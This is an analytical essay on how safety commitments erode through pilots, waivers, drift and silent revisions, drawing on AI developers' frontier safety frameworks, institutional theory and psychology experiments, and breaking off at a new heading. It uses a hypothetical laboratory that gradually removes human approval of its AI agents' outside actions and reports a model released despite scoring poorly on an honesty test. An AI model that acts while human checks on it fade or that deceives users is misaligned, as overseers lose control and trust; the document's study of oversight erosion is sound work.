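# The incremental weakening of safety commitments through pilot programmes and staged rollbacks

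## What it means to weaken a commitment without repealing it

A safety commitment is a stated duty to do something, or not to do it, under given conditions. Legislatures impose such duties by law, and companies adopt them voluntarily, as AI developers have done since 2023 by publishing policies on dangerous models. A commitment can be openly repealed, but it can also weaken while formally remaining in place. For example, a regulator might exempt a few participants for a trial and then extend the trial, or a company might postpone a deadline or change a "will" to a "may". Erosion is a loss of the protection a commitment gives, through steps that do not openly repeal it.

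Suppose a laboratory requires an employee to approve every action its AI agent (a model that carries out tasks by itself with software tools) takes outside the company's network, including emails, purchases and code uploads. Approvals slow the work, so the laboratory runs a three-month pilot in which one team's agent may take "low-risk" actions without approval. These are calendar invitations and replies to existing contacts, which make up about a tenth of all outside actions. Nothing bad happens, and the managers extend the pilot to all teams and drop its end date. A year later they redefine "low-risk" to include purchases under $500 and code uploads to known partners, and employees now approve only three outside actions in ten. The company's website still says "Humans approve the outside actions of our agents", and nobody has proposed deleting that sentence.

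### The parts of a commitment

It helps to break a rule into its components. *A Grammar of Institutions*, by the political scientists Crawford and Ostrom, sorts statements about conduct into rules, norms and shared strategies according to the components they contain. A rule includes a consequence for breach. Without that consequence it becomes a norm, and if the "must" is also removed, it becomes a shared strategy, which describes how people usually behave. For safety commitments, a slightly longer list of components is useful.

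| Part | The laboratory's original rule | A weaker version under the same headline |
|---|---|---|
| Trigger | Any action outside the network | Any action that a software filter scores as risky |
| Required act | An employee approves it beforehand | An employee may review it afterwards |
| Scope | All agents | Agents sold to customers, but not those in use in-house |
| Exceptions | None | "Low-risk" actions |
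| Who decides | A safety team outside the product group | The product manager |
| Consequence of breach | The agent goes offline until an inquiry ends | The team files a note |
| Date | In force now, with no end | In force "once the tools are ready" |

Frontier safety frameworks provide real examples for every row. In these published policies, AI developers set out which model capabilities require which safeguards. Twelve companies had one by December 2025, according to *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), a survey by METR, a non-profit that tests models for dangerous abilities. Nine of the twelve rely on capability thresholds, which are levels of ability, set in advance, beyond which a model requires stronger safeguards. OpenAI set one at the point where a model gives a novice with basic technical training meaningful help in creating a known biological or chemical threat.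 Its policy was not to release a model past that threshold until it had sufficiently reduced the risk.

*Silent Revision* (Zhu, 2026) traced 710 commitments across twelve pairs of successive framework versions and published the wording before and after for many of them. One of Google DeepMind's triggers concerned AI that speeds up AI research, with progress "substantially accelerating (e.g. 2x) from 2020–2024 rates". The next version replaced the dated baseline with "historical rates". The "2x" was only an example, but the dates were a fixed part of the trigger. Without them, two assessors can look at the same progress and disagree about whether it meets the trigger.

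Deleting two words can narrow a commitment's scope. In early 2025 Meta replaced its framework file without changing the version number, and removed "match or" from the statement of which models the framework covered. This excluded models that equalled the frontier but did not exceed it. OpenAI used a footnote to create an exception under which models derived from one below its High threshold ordinarily need no further safety measures. One framework named three councils as decision-makers, but its successor referred to an "appropriate governance function". Microsoft changed its promise to discuss possible improvements to its framework from every six months to at least every twelve. Meta also changed its response to a model that tested as high-risk from "Do not release" to "Deploy with mitigations".

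A commitment can be weakened by changing its verb, which is the change people look for first. Zhu ranks "must" and "will" as the strongest wording, followed by "intend to" and "aim to", then "may" and "consider", and finally "recommend". The plain present tense ranks with "must" and "will", since "we test every model" is a standing promise. In one case, a promise that a safety case (a written argument that a model is safe enough) "will be updated through red-teaming" (deliberate attack by testers) was weakened to "may be updated if deemed necessary". But most of the material changes Zhu found were to scope, actor or consequence, so a reader who checks only the verbs will miss them.

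### Pilots, waivers, rollbacks and expiry dates

A pilot is a trial that puts some participants under different rules for a limited time to study the result. In its guide *Evaluating pilot programs* (2025), the Australian Treasury asks officials to specify beforehand what they are testing, on whom, where, for how long and with which measurable outcomes, to prepare for a decision on whether to expand the pilot. A pilot that concerns a legal duty is usually a temporary departure from the general rule. Ranchordás (2021), in *Experimental Regulations and Regulatory Sandboxes*, gives the example of a government that lets drivers exceed the speed limit by 20 km/h at weekends on certain highways, then compares traffic flow and air quality there with roads where the old limit still applies.

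Without that comparison, a trial tests little. Yet Ranchordás and van Klink (2022) complain in *Editorial* that experiments in law and policy often have "loose evaluation frameworks". Ranchordás adds that even a poor experiment can convey a "false appearance of objectivity" that suits a political purpose.

Another problem with trials of safeguards is that safeguards often exist to stop rare events. Suppose one in 10,000 unchecked outside actions does serious harm. A pilot that covers 2,000 such actions will then pass without any serious harm about 82% of the time, since (1 − 1/10,000)^2,000 ≈ 0.82. It would take about 30,000 unchecked actions to bring that figure down to 5%. The laboratory's managers saw nothing go wrong in three months, but they would probably have seen the same if the exemption were unsafe.

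A waiver is permission for a named party not to follow a rule that still binds everyone else. *Regulatory Waivers and Exemptions* (2017), a recommendation from ACUS, which advises US federal agencies on procedure, defends waivers in emergencies and when a general rule fits a situation badly. It also warns that waivers can favour some parties over similar ones, and it asks agencies to announce how long each waiver lasts and to explain it in writing. A waiver need not test anything, but a pilot is supposed to, so a pilot that nobody evaluates is in effect a waiver for a group.

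A staged rollback removes a safeguard in several steps, by scope, date or group. Pilots and waivers can turn out to be early steps in a rollback, even if the people who start them don't plan one. An escape clause is part of a commitment and lets the party bound by it relax its terms under stated conditions. Zhu quotes one from OpenAI's 2025 framework as an example of an announced weakening. It allows the company to adjust its safeguards if another developer releases a comparably dangerous system without comparable protection.

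Sunset clauses give a provision an expiry date. According to UK Parliament's glossary entry *Sunset clause*, they are meant to let Parliament decide on the merits again after a fixed period. The House of Commons first ordered in 1811 that every temporary law state its precise duration in a distinct clause, and a shorter form of the order still stands (UK Parliament, 2022). According to Capitol Weekly, pilot projects in California often come with a date on which the provision lapses without a further vote. An expiry date protects a safety duty when it applies to the exemption, because the duty then returns unless someone makes the case for renewal. A date on the safeguard itself means that someone has to make the case for keeping it. The laboratory's pilot had a protective end date until the managers dropped it.

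### Text, practice and protection

Anyone who claims that a commitment has weakened should say whether they are measuring its text (the wording in force), its practice (what people do) or its protection (the harm it actually averts). Any of the three can be strong while the others are weak. Britain's Easter Act 1928, for example, fixes a date for Easter, but no minister has ever brought it into force, so the text has neither practice nor protection behind it. The Westminster Foundation for Democracy (2022) describes it as the famous case of "law but not law".

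A company's practice can also weaken before its written commitment does. Gallagher's *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments*, which draws on monitoring by the Midas Project, a watchdog group critical of the industry, reports that in August 2025 xAI committed not to deploy any model that lies more than half the time on MASK, a test of honesty. A week later xAI released Grok Code Fast 1, which had scored 71.9%. xAI said the threshold did not apply to a model designed for coding. A numerical MASK limit remained in its framework until June 2026, when, by Zhu's comparison, xAI replaced it with general language about acceptable risk. Someone relying only on the documents would date the weakening to 2026, while someone who watched the releases and did not accept xAI's explanation would date it to 2025.

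Protection is the hardest of the three to observe, and it can fall while the other two stay the same. If the laboratory had never run a pilot but its agents had become fifty times busier, the employee who used to read ten requests an hour would now be clicking through five hundred. A human would still approve every action, but the approval would provide almost no protection. Political scientists call this policy drift, in which a rule achieves something different because circumstances change and the rule does not. They distinguish it from layering, in which new rules are added beside an old one that gradually matters less, and conversion, in which an existing rule or body is turned to a new purpose without a rewrite.

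Conversely, a developer can delete a promise and still do what it promised, or move the duty into a companion document, which Zhu records separately as relocation. The number of weakened sentences therefore doesn't measure how much protection has been lost.

### Three readings of a looser rule

An outsider who learns that the laboratory's employees now approve three in ten actions might see this as erosion, the correction of a bad rule, or an open change of mind.

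The argument that safety commitments erode rests on incentives. Gallagher argues that a company that slows down loses ground to competitors that do not, and that companies that write their own safety rules and judge their own compliance will predictably relax those rules. Nobody has to be negligent or dishonest for this to happen. Each relaxation meets a real commercial need and looks small compared with the one before.

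Some rules, however, deserve to be loosened. ACUS observes that agencies sometimes issue waivers frequently because a regulation is outdated or ineffective, and that amending or rescinding it may then be better. In a companion recommendation, ACUS encourages agencies to collect data throughout the life of a rule, including after it takes effect, which is of little use unless they can act on what they learn. The laboratory's employees might well review requests more carefully if they saw thirty serious ones a day instead of thousands of calendar invitations, in which case the exemption improved protection by narrowing the rule. AI developers make a similar argument. In a passage that METR reproduces, Microsoft justified qualitative thresholds by the flexibility they offer while understanding of frontier risk is still "nascent and evolving".

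Some of the evidence fits both readings. Gallagher quotes Holden Karnofsky, who helped design Anthropic's original policy, on the enormous pressure it created to declare that models lacked the relevant capabilities. Karnofsky did not think the company had made unreasonable calls as a result. Gallagher takes this as a sign of commercial pressure weakening a promise, and it may be. But the rule was arguably also badly designed, because an honest test result could be ruinous under it.

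Openly changing a commitment is a different case. Meta stated in its own change log that it had moved from "Do not release" to "Deploy with mitigations". The decision may have been reckless, but critics knew what had changed. A single revision can also mix open and unannounced changes. Anthropic's 2026 rewrite of its policy combined a reversal that the company explained at length with smaller removals that it did not mention.

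### What would tell them apart

The most useful evidence of whether a pilot was genuine dates from before the change. According to Ranchordás, the law usually requires an experiment to have a mandate that sets out its objectives, duration and evaluation criteria. One could also require the mandate to state what result would end the exemption, because if the laboratory's managers cannot name one, they were not really running a test.

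What the company learned between steps also matters. Suppose employees had refused one in fifty of the now-exempt actions before the exemption. The bad-rule reading would then be hard to defend. If they had refused none in 40,000, the true refusal rate would very probably be below one in 13,000, and the reading would look strong, provided the employees had been paying attention. It also matters whether something else now serves the old rule's purpose. ACUS would let parties apply for a waiver by showing that their conduct achieves the same purpose as full compliance, and it is reasonable to ask the same of a company that relaxes its own rule.

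The direction of changes is weaker evidence than it seems. Of the 306 changes to existing commitments that Zhu counted as material, 230, or three in four, weakened, removed or relocated the commitment. But no theory predicts that revisions should split evenly, and a first draft that was too strict would also be loosened repeatedly.

Whether the publisher discloses a change is a better guide, though a limited one. A silent revision is a material change to a published policy that the publisher leaves out of its own account of changes. On Zhu's strict measure, which also counts changes that the account only half identifies, 70% of weakenings were silent, compared with 52% of strengthenings. The gap nearly disappears (33% against 30%) if only complete omissions count. Language models did most of the coding under one author's supervision, and Zhu adds that silence does not prove motive, since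 the people who write change logs may simply prefer to highlight new provisions.

Whatever the evidence, the current version of a commitment should be compared with the original rather than with the previous version. The laboratory's last change covered only small purchases and trusted partners, but seven in ten approvals have been removed since the commitment was first made.

No single kind of evidence covers text, practice and protection. Theories of institutional change explain how a rule can lose force without repeal, but they do not show that a particular rule has. Experiments can isolate whether people notice a change made in small steps, though the tasks are much simpler than managing a laboratory or a regulator. Public programmes with long records, such as American limits on the speed of slaughter lines, let researchers compare rules with conduct and sometimes with outcomes, although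 much else changed in the same years. Successive versions of AI policies show exactly how the wording changed, but not how developers behaved. Evidence of what developers did when a model was ready to ship comes mostly from their own reports and those of their critics. The AI laws of 2025 and 2026 show which duties legislators postponed or narrowed, but it is too early to measure most of the protection at stake.

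## Theories of gradual change in rules

Political scientists call lasting rules and the bodies that apply them "institutions", from constitutions to pension schemes. For a long time they mostly explained why institutions stay the same, and they attributed change to sudden outside shocks. In 2005 Streeck and Thelen objected in *Introduction*, the opening chapter of a book on rich democracies, that scholars tended to treat every change as a minor adjustment that kept the existing system going.

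The British House of Lords is a good example of what such a record misses. Mahoney and Thelen's *A Theory of Gradual Institutional Change* recounts that the early Labour Party wanted to abolish the chamber but never did. Instead, a Liberal government cut its powers in 1911, a Conservative one added life peers in 1958, and a Labour one removed most of the hereditary peers at the turn of the century. The chamber that landowners once used to guard their interests now has a reputation for defending civil liberties. Many people would call that an improvement, so these theories cover gradual change in any direction, not only erosion.

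### Four ways a rule can change

Mahoney and Thelen, following Streeck and Thelen, sort gradual change into displacement, layering, drift and conversion.

In displacement, people remove old rules and introduce new ones, either suddenly or slowly. In China and Cuba, new market institutions competed with state-controlled ones and gradually drew people away from them. A looser regime could displace a safety rule in the same way if firms were free to choose between the two.

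Public pensions are a case of layering. Social Democrats across Europe stopped conservatives from dismantling public pensions, but could not stop conservatives from adding voluntary private pensions alongside them. Conservatives hope that the private schemes will gradually shift the balance from public to private provision.

Drift needs no new rule. *Drift and conversion* (Hacker, Pierson and Thelen, 2015) gives the US minimum wage as an example. It is not indexed to inflation, so its value falls as prices rise until Congress raises it, and anyone who wants a lower minimum wage only has to block an increase. Safety regulators are exposed to drift too. *The Political Effects of Policy Drift* (Galvin and Hacker, 2020) mentions agencies whose number of inspectors does not keep up with the activity they regulate.

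The Sherman Antitrust Act of 1890 is an example of conversion. Congress passed it to break up business trusts that acted "in restraint of trade". Corporations then persuaded federal courts that union organising was also in restraint of trade, and used the Act against unions.

Real cases often mix the types. For example, the imaginary laboratory whose employees had to approve every outside action of its AI agents used both layering and conversion. Its pilot layered a "low-risk" exemption onto the rule. Managers had created the "low-risk" category for calendar invitations, but later converted it by stretching it to cover code uploads.

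### Which kind of change to expect

Hacker (2004), in *Privatizing Risk without Privatizing the Welfare State*, uses two questions to explain where to expect each type of change: how easily a policy's opponents could achieve their aims while working within it, and how hard it would be to replace. The first depends largely on how much discretion the policy gives to the people who apply it, and the second on the political system, for instance on how many bodies can veto a new law. Mahoney and Thelen adapted this scheme, with different results.

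| Formal change | Discretion in applying the rule | Hacker expects | Mahoney and Thelen expect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hard | Low | Drift | Layering |
| Hard | High | Conversion | Drift |
| Easy | Low | Layering | Displacement |
| Easy | High | Formal revision | Conversion |

The two accounts disagree in every row, partly because they define their terms differently. Hacker's measure of discretion also includes the strength of a policy's supporters, while Mahoney and Thelen assume that veto players can block new ways of applying a rule as well as new wording. Even so, someone who knew both facts about a safety rule would get a different forecast from each account.

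Béland and Powell (2016), in *Continuity and change in social policy*, make the common criticism that theories of gradual change often use conversion, layering and drift to describe episodes of change without explaining them. They also cite the complaint that scholars call changes "significant" without saying what would count as significant. Capoccia, in *When do institutions “bite”?*, adds that these theories can make rules look easier to change than they are, because they focus on how people reshape rules and neglect the conditions under which rules hold. For example, whoever controls the timetable of reform can delay it until the public loses interest. Defenders of a safety rule could use that power to protect the rule, but a laboratory could also use it to keep a pilot running despite calls to end it.

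Rocco and Thurston (2013), in *From metaphors to measures*, addressed the lack of clear empirical signs for telling drift, conversion and layering apart. They set out observable indicators for several mechanisms of gradual change and checked them against existing studies in political economy. This is a weaker test than applying the indicators to new cases, because scholars had already classified the changes in the existing studies.

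Such indicators are easy to suggest for safety rules. Layering adds dated text. Conversion leaves the text unchanged, but a memo or ruling should show when people began to read it differently. Drift leaves neither new text nor a record of reinterpretation, so the evidence has to be a falling ratio, such as inspectors per plant or seconds per approval, and ideally also rejected proposals to update the rule. These indicators would establish what kind of change took place, but not that anyone intended it or that the public is less safe.

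### Cutting without taking the blame

Some gradual change is deliberate, and political scientists have studied why people who want to cut a policy prefer to do it unnoticed. This work starts from Paul Pierson's argument in *Dismantling the Welfare State?* (1994), summarised by Hacker, that creating a social programme gives concentrated benefits to some people at a small cost to everyone else, whereas cutting it imposes concentrated losses for gains that hardly anyone notices. A politician who cuts pensions can therefore expect more blame than credit.

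Pierson wrote that politicians can limit the blame for a cut by obscuring it, dividing the people it would hurt, or compensating some of them. In 1980, for instance, Margaret Thatcher's government tied the British state pension to prices instead of earnings. No pensioner's payment got smaller, but the pension fell further behind wages year after year. A pilot programme can do all three. It looks like a technical matter, it touches only a few participants at a time, and its sponsors can promise extra monitoring to those who object.

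*Dismantling Public Policy* (Bauer, Jordan, Green-Pedersen and colleagues, 2012) classifies dismantling by whether politicians decide to make a cut and whether they want people to see it. In dismantling by default, they make no decision and draw no attention, as when the laboratory never hires more reviewers while its agents get busier. In arena shifting, they decide to move the matter somewhere less visible, for example from a safety committee to individual product managers. In active dismantling, they cut openly and hope to win credit for it. In symbolic action, they loudly announce a cut but leave the policy largely intact, so anyone who counts announcements will overestimate how much the protection has fallen.

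Pierson's argument explains why welfare programmes are hard to cut, but for many safety rules the pattern of gains and losses is reversed. Loosening a rule concentrates the gains on the firms that have to follow it and spreads a slightly higher risk over many people. Hacker contrasts Social Security, whose elderly recipients are well placed to fight cuts, with cash assistance for the poor, whose recipients could not defend it effectively in 1996. The people a safety rule protects are in an even weaker position, because someone who avoids an accident seldom knows which rule prevented it. A disaster does bring blame, but by then the people who loosened the rule may have left their posts.

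### How a trial turns into an exemption

Pilots have some further features that can make a temporary exemption permanent, even if everyone involved is honest.

Selection can bias a pilot's results. If participation is voluntary, as it was for the plants in the American meat inspection trial that began in 1997, the participants may well be better than average. Suppose half of a company's teams make a serious error in one unchecked action out of 20,000, and the other half in one out of 2,000. If only the careful teams volunteer, the pilot will measure a rate of one in 20,000. Once the company extends the exemption to everyone, the rate will be about one in 3,600 (assuming all teams are equally busy), five and a half times as high. Selection can also work the other way, since firms with unusually dangerous operations may find a rule most burdensome and so be the keenest to volunteer. But a regulator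 that admits only applicants with good safety records excludes most of those firms.

A pilot also produces lopsided data. The exempted teams can report how much time they saved, but the teams still under the old rule have no figure for the harm it prevented unless somebody estimates it. At the laboratory, the best evidence of that harm was the list of actions that employees had refused. Once the exemption began, nobody refused anything in the exempted category, so the list stopped growing when it would have been most useful. After the managers extended the exemption to all teams, no comparison group remained.

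What about the accident record itself? The formula that gave an unsafe pilot of 2,000 actions an 82% chance of a clean record also works backwards, from n clean runs to the unknown accident rate p. The 95% upper bound on p is the value at which the probability of n runs without an accident falls to 5%:

(1 − p)^n = 0.05

Taking logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) ≈ −3. When p is small, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so the bound is about 3/n. Statisticians call this the rule of three.

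After 300 clean runs the bound is therefore about 1%. A system with a true accident rate of 1% would complete 300 runs without an accident about 4.9% of the time, so 1% is at the edge of what the trial can exclude. The trial can't exclude a rate of 0.9%, so it doesn't show that the true rate is comfortably below 1%. The laboratory's pilot, with 2,000 clean actions, gives a bound of 0.15%. If its teams later take 20,000 such actions a month, the pilot's perfect record is compatible with as many as 30 serious errors a month.

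The rule of three assumes that the runs are independent, that the accident rate is constant, that someone would notice every accident, and that later use resembles the trial. Independence is doubtful for AI agents because copies of one model share its flaws, so 300 nearly identical calendar invitations might amount to only a few different tests. But 3/n is an upper bound, so the true rate may be far lower, and people with good evidence from elsewhere, such as decades of experience with a similar machine, are entitled to use it.

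While this inconclusive evidence comes in, participants begin to rely on the exemption. Hacker's account of ERISA, an American law of 1974 on employee benefits, illustrates the process, although ERISA was not a pilot. A clause that almost nobody noticed at the time exempted health plans from state regulation if employers financed them directly. Corporations rushed to set up such plans. From then on they needed only to prevent Congress from revising the clause, which was relatively easy given their lobbying strength and the complexity of the issue. Pierson (2000) makes the general point that some courses of action, once introduced, are almost impossible to reverse. At the laboratory, the managers might reassign the employees who used to approve actions and promise customers faster service. Bringing the old rule back would then cost more than keeping it would have. (Participants who believe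 that an exemption will really end on a given date have less reason to invest in it.)

The burden of proof moves as well. Before the pilot, supporters of the exemption had to show that it was safe, but two years later, supporters of the old rule have to show that the exemption is dangerous. In American politics, as Galvin and Hacker observe, it is generally much harder to update a policy than to block an update, so it matters a great deal which side needs the change. It matters even more when harm is rare. By the rule of three, 2,000 actions without harm can't prove that the exemption is safe, and they don't prove that it is dangerous either, so the side with the burden of proof will lose.

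The outcome is not inevitable. Galvin and Hacker followed four American policies that had drifted (labour law, health care, welfare and disability insurance) and found that the groups harmed by drift adapt or fight back, and that new groups form around the problems it creates. Two of the cases, health care and welfare, ended in major legislation. Galvin and Hacker picked the four cases for their variety, so that proportion can't be used to estimate how often drift leads to major legislation in general.

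### Ten cuts of 5%

Eventually people stop thinking of a pilot exemption as a trial and use it as the starting point for the next proposal. Mahoney and Thelen remark that gradual changes are often recognisable as change only over a longer period than scholars usually consider. Regulators who compare each version of a rule with the one before often miss gradual change for the same reason.

Suppose a regulator rejects any revision that removes more than 10% of the protection in the current version. A company proposes ten successive revisions, each removing 5% of what is left. The regulator approves all of them, which leaves 0.95^10 ≈ 0.60 of the original protection, a loss of about 40%. Had the regulator compared each version with the original instead, it would have approved two revisions (a total loss of 9.75%) and rejected the third (14.3%).

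This calculation assumes that one can measure protection on a single scale, that every revision removes the same share of what remains, and that nobody adds protection along the way. The first assumption is the most serious limitation, because real safety rules rarely come with such a number. The second matters less. If each revision instead removed five points from the original hundred, 50 would remain after ten revisions, and even the tenth cut (from 55 to 50) would be a 9.1% reduction and would pass.

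Harm can also grow faster than the cuts that cause it. If two independent checks each catch 90% of dangerous errors, 1% get past both. If one revision weakens the first check by 5% and another does the same to the second, each catches 85.5%, and about 2.1% of errors get past both. The harm has more than doubled, though each revision was well within the tolerance.

The regulator in this example sees every cut and measures it correctly, but still loses 40% of the protection only because of what it compares each version with. Inattention, which psychologists have studied in experiments, would add to the loss.

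### The case for provisional rules

Charles Sabel and Jonathan Zeitlin would object to treating the original version of a rule as the standard. In *Learning from Difference* (2008), they use examples from the European Union to describe an approach they call experimentalist governance. Central and local bodies first agree on broad goals and provisional ways of measuring progress. Local bodies may then pursue the goals as they see fit, but in return they must regularly report their results and explain them to their peers. Everyone then revises the goals, measures and procedures in light of those results, and the cycle starts again.

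The case for revising rules gradually is strongest when rule-makers know little about what they are regulating. They will forbid some harmless things and overlook some dangerous ones, and they can't tell which until somebody tries them. Refusing to revise a rule doesn't keep its protection constant either, since Hacker argues that a policy is most likely to drift when it is hard to adapt from within and hard to change from outside.

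Provisional rules can also become stricter. Supporters of experimentalism cite the Montreal Protocol, the treaty on ozone-depleting chemicals, as one example. In 1987 governments agreed that industrialised countries would halve their use of the main CFCs by the end of the 1990s. As evidence of the damage accumulated and substitutes appeared, they agreed to a complete phase-out by 2000, then brought the date forward to 1996. Countries could apply for temporary exemptions, for instance for asthma inhalers, and experts reviewed the applications. The exemptions shrank as alternatives became available, the opposite of what happened with ERISA.

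Discretion in applying a rule can have the same effect. Mahoney and Thelen cite the 1964 Civil Rights Act, in which Congress deliberately gave the new Equal Employment Opportunity Commission very little power. Officials worked with civil rights groups to bring cases, and the courts interpreted the law so broadly that it became the basis of one of the strongest affirmative action regimes in the world.

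To guard against bad faith, Sabel and Zeitlin also favour "penalty defaults", rules so unattractive that the parties would rather cooperate than fall back on them. A pilot could do this by automatically returning any participant who fails to report to the old rule, which would put the burden of proof back on those who want the exemption. An experimentalist and someone worried about erosion could well agree to a pilot on those terms. Both would object to the laboratory's pilot, which had no set measure of success and soon had no end date.

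They would still disagree about how much trials can teach when the harm is rare and severe. Governments could count CFC production every year, but if serious accidents happen once in 10,000 actions, waiting for them is a slow and damaging way to learn. The experimentalist's best reply is that near misses are usually much more common. If there were fifty near misses for every serious accident, a pilot of 2,000 actions should produce about ten near misses, and finding none would be strong evidence of safety. But somebody has to look for them, and the laboratory's exemption was meant to free employees from having to look.

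## Experiments on whether people notice gradual change

The regulator who approved ten cuts of 5% saw every one of them. Psychologists have instead studied whether people overlook small changes, or notice them but mind them less. Vision research gave them a reason to expect people to overlook small changes, since people often miss gradual changes to a picture in front of them. But the experiment that applies this idea most directly to people who check others' conduct has not held up, and one of its two authors no longer stands by it.

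### Approving an estimate that creeps up

Gino and Bazerman (2009), in *When misconduct goes unnoticed*, asked participants to act as auditors. They saw 16 pictures of a jar holding about $10 in pennies, each with an estimate of the sum below it. To approve an estimate, they had to sign a statement that they honestly believed it was within 10% of the truth. They earned 4% of every estimate they approved, but a computer checked one estimate in ten and took $5 from anyone who had approved a false one. Approving a $14 estimate therefore earned 56 cents and cost 50 cents on average, so participants had almost nothing to gain from knowingly signing a false statement.

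One group saw accurate estimates for ten rounds and then a jump to $14. The other group saw estimates that rose by about 40 cents a round and also reached $14 in round 11. Both groups then saw the same estimates for the last six rounds. In the first study, the group that saw the gradual rise approved 3.1 of these six on average, and the group that saw the jump approved 1.5. The difference was about 0.86 standard deviations, which is large by psychologists' standards. Three more studies varied the task or the pay.

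| Study | Participants | Approvers' pay | Approval after a gradual rise | Approval after a sudden jump |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 76 | 4% of approved estimates, with a possible $5 penalty | 52% | 24% |
| 2 | 74 | As in Study 1 | 43% | 12% |
| 3, first half of the sample | 73 | As in Study 1 | 56% | 32% |
| 3, second half of the sample | 75 | A flat fee | 31% | 16% |
| 4 | 65 | $1 for each correct verdict | 19% | 3% |

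These numbers are now weak evidence. In February 2025 Bazerman wrote on Many Co-Authors, a website where Gino's co-authors report on the data behind their joint papers, that he had taken part in a direct replication of a representative study from the paper. The replication did not confirm the original result, and he had lost faith in the paper's claims. He also reported that Gino was involved in collecting the data for all four studies, that he never had access to the raw data, and that he does not have the data needed to reproduce the results.

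Data Colada's *Clusterfake* is the first of four blog posts alleging fraud in other papers that Gino co-authored. She has denied the allegations. They are a reason for caution about the 2009 paper, but they don't concern it and so aren't evidence against its result. The failed replication is evidence against it, although it covered only one of the four studies and can't prove that the effect is zero. Without raw data to check, there seems to be little reason to prefer the original result.

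Even if the result had held up, it would not have shown that the approvers failed to notice anything. By round 11 the gradual group had seen seven estimates outside the 10% limit, without feedback on any of them, and the other group had seen none, so the gradual group may have learned a wrong value for the jar. In Study 2, Gino and Bazerman asked participants to make their own estimates after round 12, and the gradual group's averaged $11.14, compared with $10.23 in the other group. But anyone who believed that the jar held $11.14 should still have rejected $14, so a mistaken belief could explain only part of the leniency.

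Gino and Bazerman argued that some of the effect was unconscious. In Study 3, the gradual group took 5.6 seconds on average to decide, compared with 7.4 for the group that saw a sudden jump. The gradual group also produced fewer words like "fraud" or "cheat" when filling in word fragments afterwards. Both results would be expected if the jump startled people, making them slower to decide and more likely to think about cheating. The questionnaire at the end of Study 1 asked for gender, status and age, but not whether the estimates had been rising.

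The gradual group's answers also show an odd pattern. In Study 1, its approval rate rose from 26% for an estimate of $14.02 in round 11 to 61% for one of $14.01 in the next round. The other group saw the jump in round 11, but for the gradual group that round was just another 40-cent step. Gino and Bazerman noticed the increase in approvals, which occurred in both groups, and suggested that participants may have become less sensitive to repeated violations. That might explain the increase in the group that had just seen its first false estimate, but it is a poor explanation for the gradual group, which had been seeing false estimates since round 4.

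### Growing dishonesty of one's own

People who loosen a safety rule are often judging their own conduct. Welsh, Ordóñez and colleagues examined whether people's own small transgressions lead to larger ones in *The slippery slope* (2015). They explain the process by moral disengagement, in which people talk themselves out of feeling that something is wrong. A small breach is easy to excuse, and the same excuse can then be used for a slightly larger one.

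According to a summary on the website of the PRSB, the police registration board in Victoria, Australia, the team ran four experiments and concluded that moral disengagement is likely when unethical behaviour develops gradually rather than abruptly. The Association for Psychological Science's *The Slippery-Slope Effect* adds that in one experiment the team prevented cheating by having participants think about risks and bad outcomes just before they had a chance to cheat. If that holds up, it might help for reviewers to ask managers what could go wrong before asking them whether to extend an exemption.

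Garrett, Lazzaro and colleagues (2016), in *The Brain Adapts to Dishonesty*, also used jars of pennies. According to Scientific American's *Liar, Liar*, 80 adults saw a large picture of a jar for three seconds and advised a partner on how much money it held. The partner was an actor, but participants believed they were advising someone who had only a smaller picture. The researchers varied who gained from a wrong estimate. When participants themselves gained, their dishonesty grew with repetition.

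A possible explanation comes from brain scans, which showed that the signal in the amygdala, a region involved in emotion, weakened as participants repeated their self-serving lies. According to the review article *Amygdala Represents Diverse Forms of Intangible Knowledge*, a larger drop from one trial to the next predicted a larger increase in dishonesty on the trial after that. Tali Sharot, the senior author, calls this emotional adaptation, meaning that each lie feels less bad than the one before. The scans are weaker evidence for this interpretation than for the behaviour, because the amygdala takes part in many kinds of judgement and a weaker signal doesn't show which feeling has faded.

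Reis, Pfister and Foerster (2022), in *Cognitive load promotes honesty*, did not find the same increase. Participants privately rolled a die under a cup and reported the number, and the researchers promised a bigger bonus for higher numbers. Honest reports would average 3.5. In the first experiment, 40 participants made 90 reports each. The average report was 3.82 in the first half and 3.70 in the second, a fall just short of statistical significance.

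Reis and colleagues suspected that the payment scheme mattered, because they had promised money for every roll, whereas Garrett and colleagues had paid for one trial chosen at random. They tried both schemes in a second experiment with 46 participants, and lying did not increase significantly under either.

This was not a direct replication of Garrett and colleagues' experiment. Participants had to memorise strings of letters while they rolled the die. Reis and colleagues had chosen the sample size to detect an effect of that memory task, so they could easily have missed a modest trend over time. There was also little room for escalation, since participants could not report more than a six.

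Other researchers have disputed the slippery slope more directly. Jacobs, in *We Don't Gradually Glide Into Corrupt Behavior—We Jump Head First*, reports four experiments in which participants were more likely to become corrupt abruptly than gradually. Perhaps a single large breach is easier to justify than a series of small ones that each need an excuse. *When Dishonesty Becomes the Default* (2025) lists the slippery slope alongside a "cheat-at-the-end" effect, in which people cheat more when they are about to run out of chances. If participants know how many rounds are left, that effect could make cheating increase over the experiment even if nobody has got used to lying.

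It is also unclear how much of this applies to safety rules. The managers at the imaginary laboratory who extended their pilot may have believed the exemption was safe, in which case they had no guilt to get used to. The experiments are more relevant to the sentence they left on the company's website, "Humans approve the outside actions of our agents", which became a little less true with every extension.

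### Showing a slow change as yes or no

Even when people see a slow change, its presentation can affect how serious they think it is. In *Nature Human Behaviour*, Liu and colleagues (2025) showed a warming climate to some participants as a curve of winter temperatures and to others as a record of whether a lake had frozen each winter. The trends were equivalent, but participants who saw the lake record judged the impact of climate change to be greater. Liu and colleagues attribute this to a perceived sudden shift between a period when the lake usually froze and one when it often didn't, even though the temperature rose gradually.

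The same idea could apply to a safeguard. Suppose the share of outside actions that the laboratory's employees approve falls by three percentage points a month, from 100% to 28% after two years. A graph would show a steady slope, and no single month would look alarming. If the laboratory instead recorded each month whether employees approved at least 90% of outside actions, the entries would be "yes" for three months and "no" for the next twenty-one.

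But whoever sets the cut-off decides when the answer changes. With a cut-off of 25%, the laboratory would have recorded "yes" for the whole two years. A yes-or-no record also doesn't show how far the share has fallen below the cut-off, so a drop to 88% looks the same as a drop to 28%. And if the sudden shift is an illusion, it can mislead people too. Someone who saw only the yes-or-no record might look for a bad decision in the fourth month, when nothing unusual happened.

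Liu and colleagues measured how large an impact people perceived, not how accurately they judged it or what they would do about it. A display that makes a decline look more serious would do so whether or not the safeguard was useful. It might help people notice that the approvals are disappearing, but they would still have to find out whether the approvals had been preventing any harm.

### Calling a change a trial

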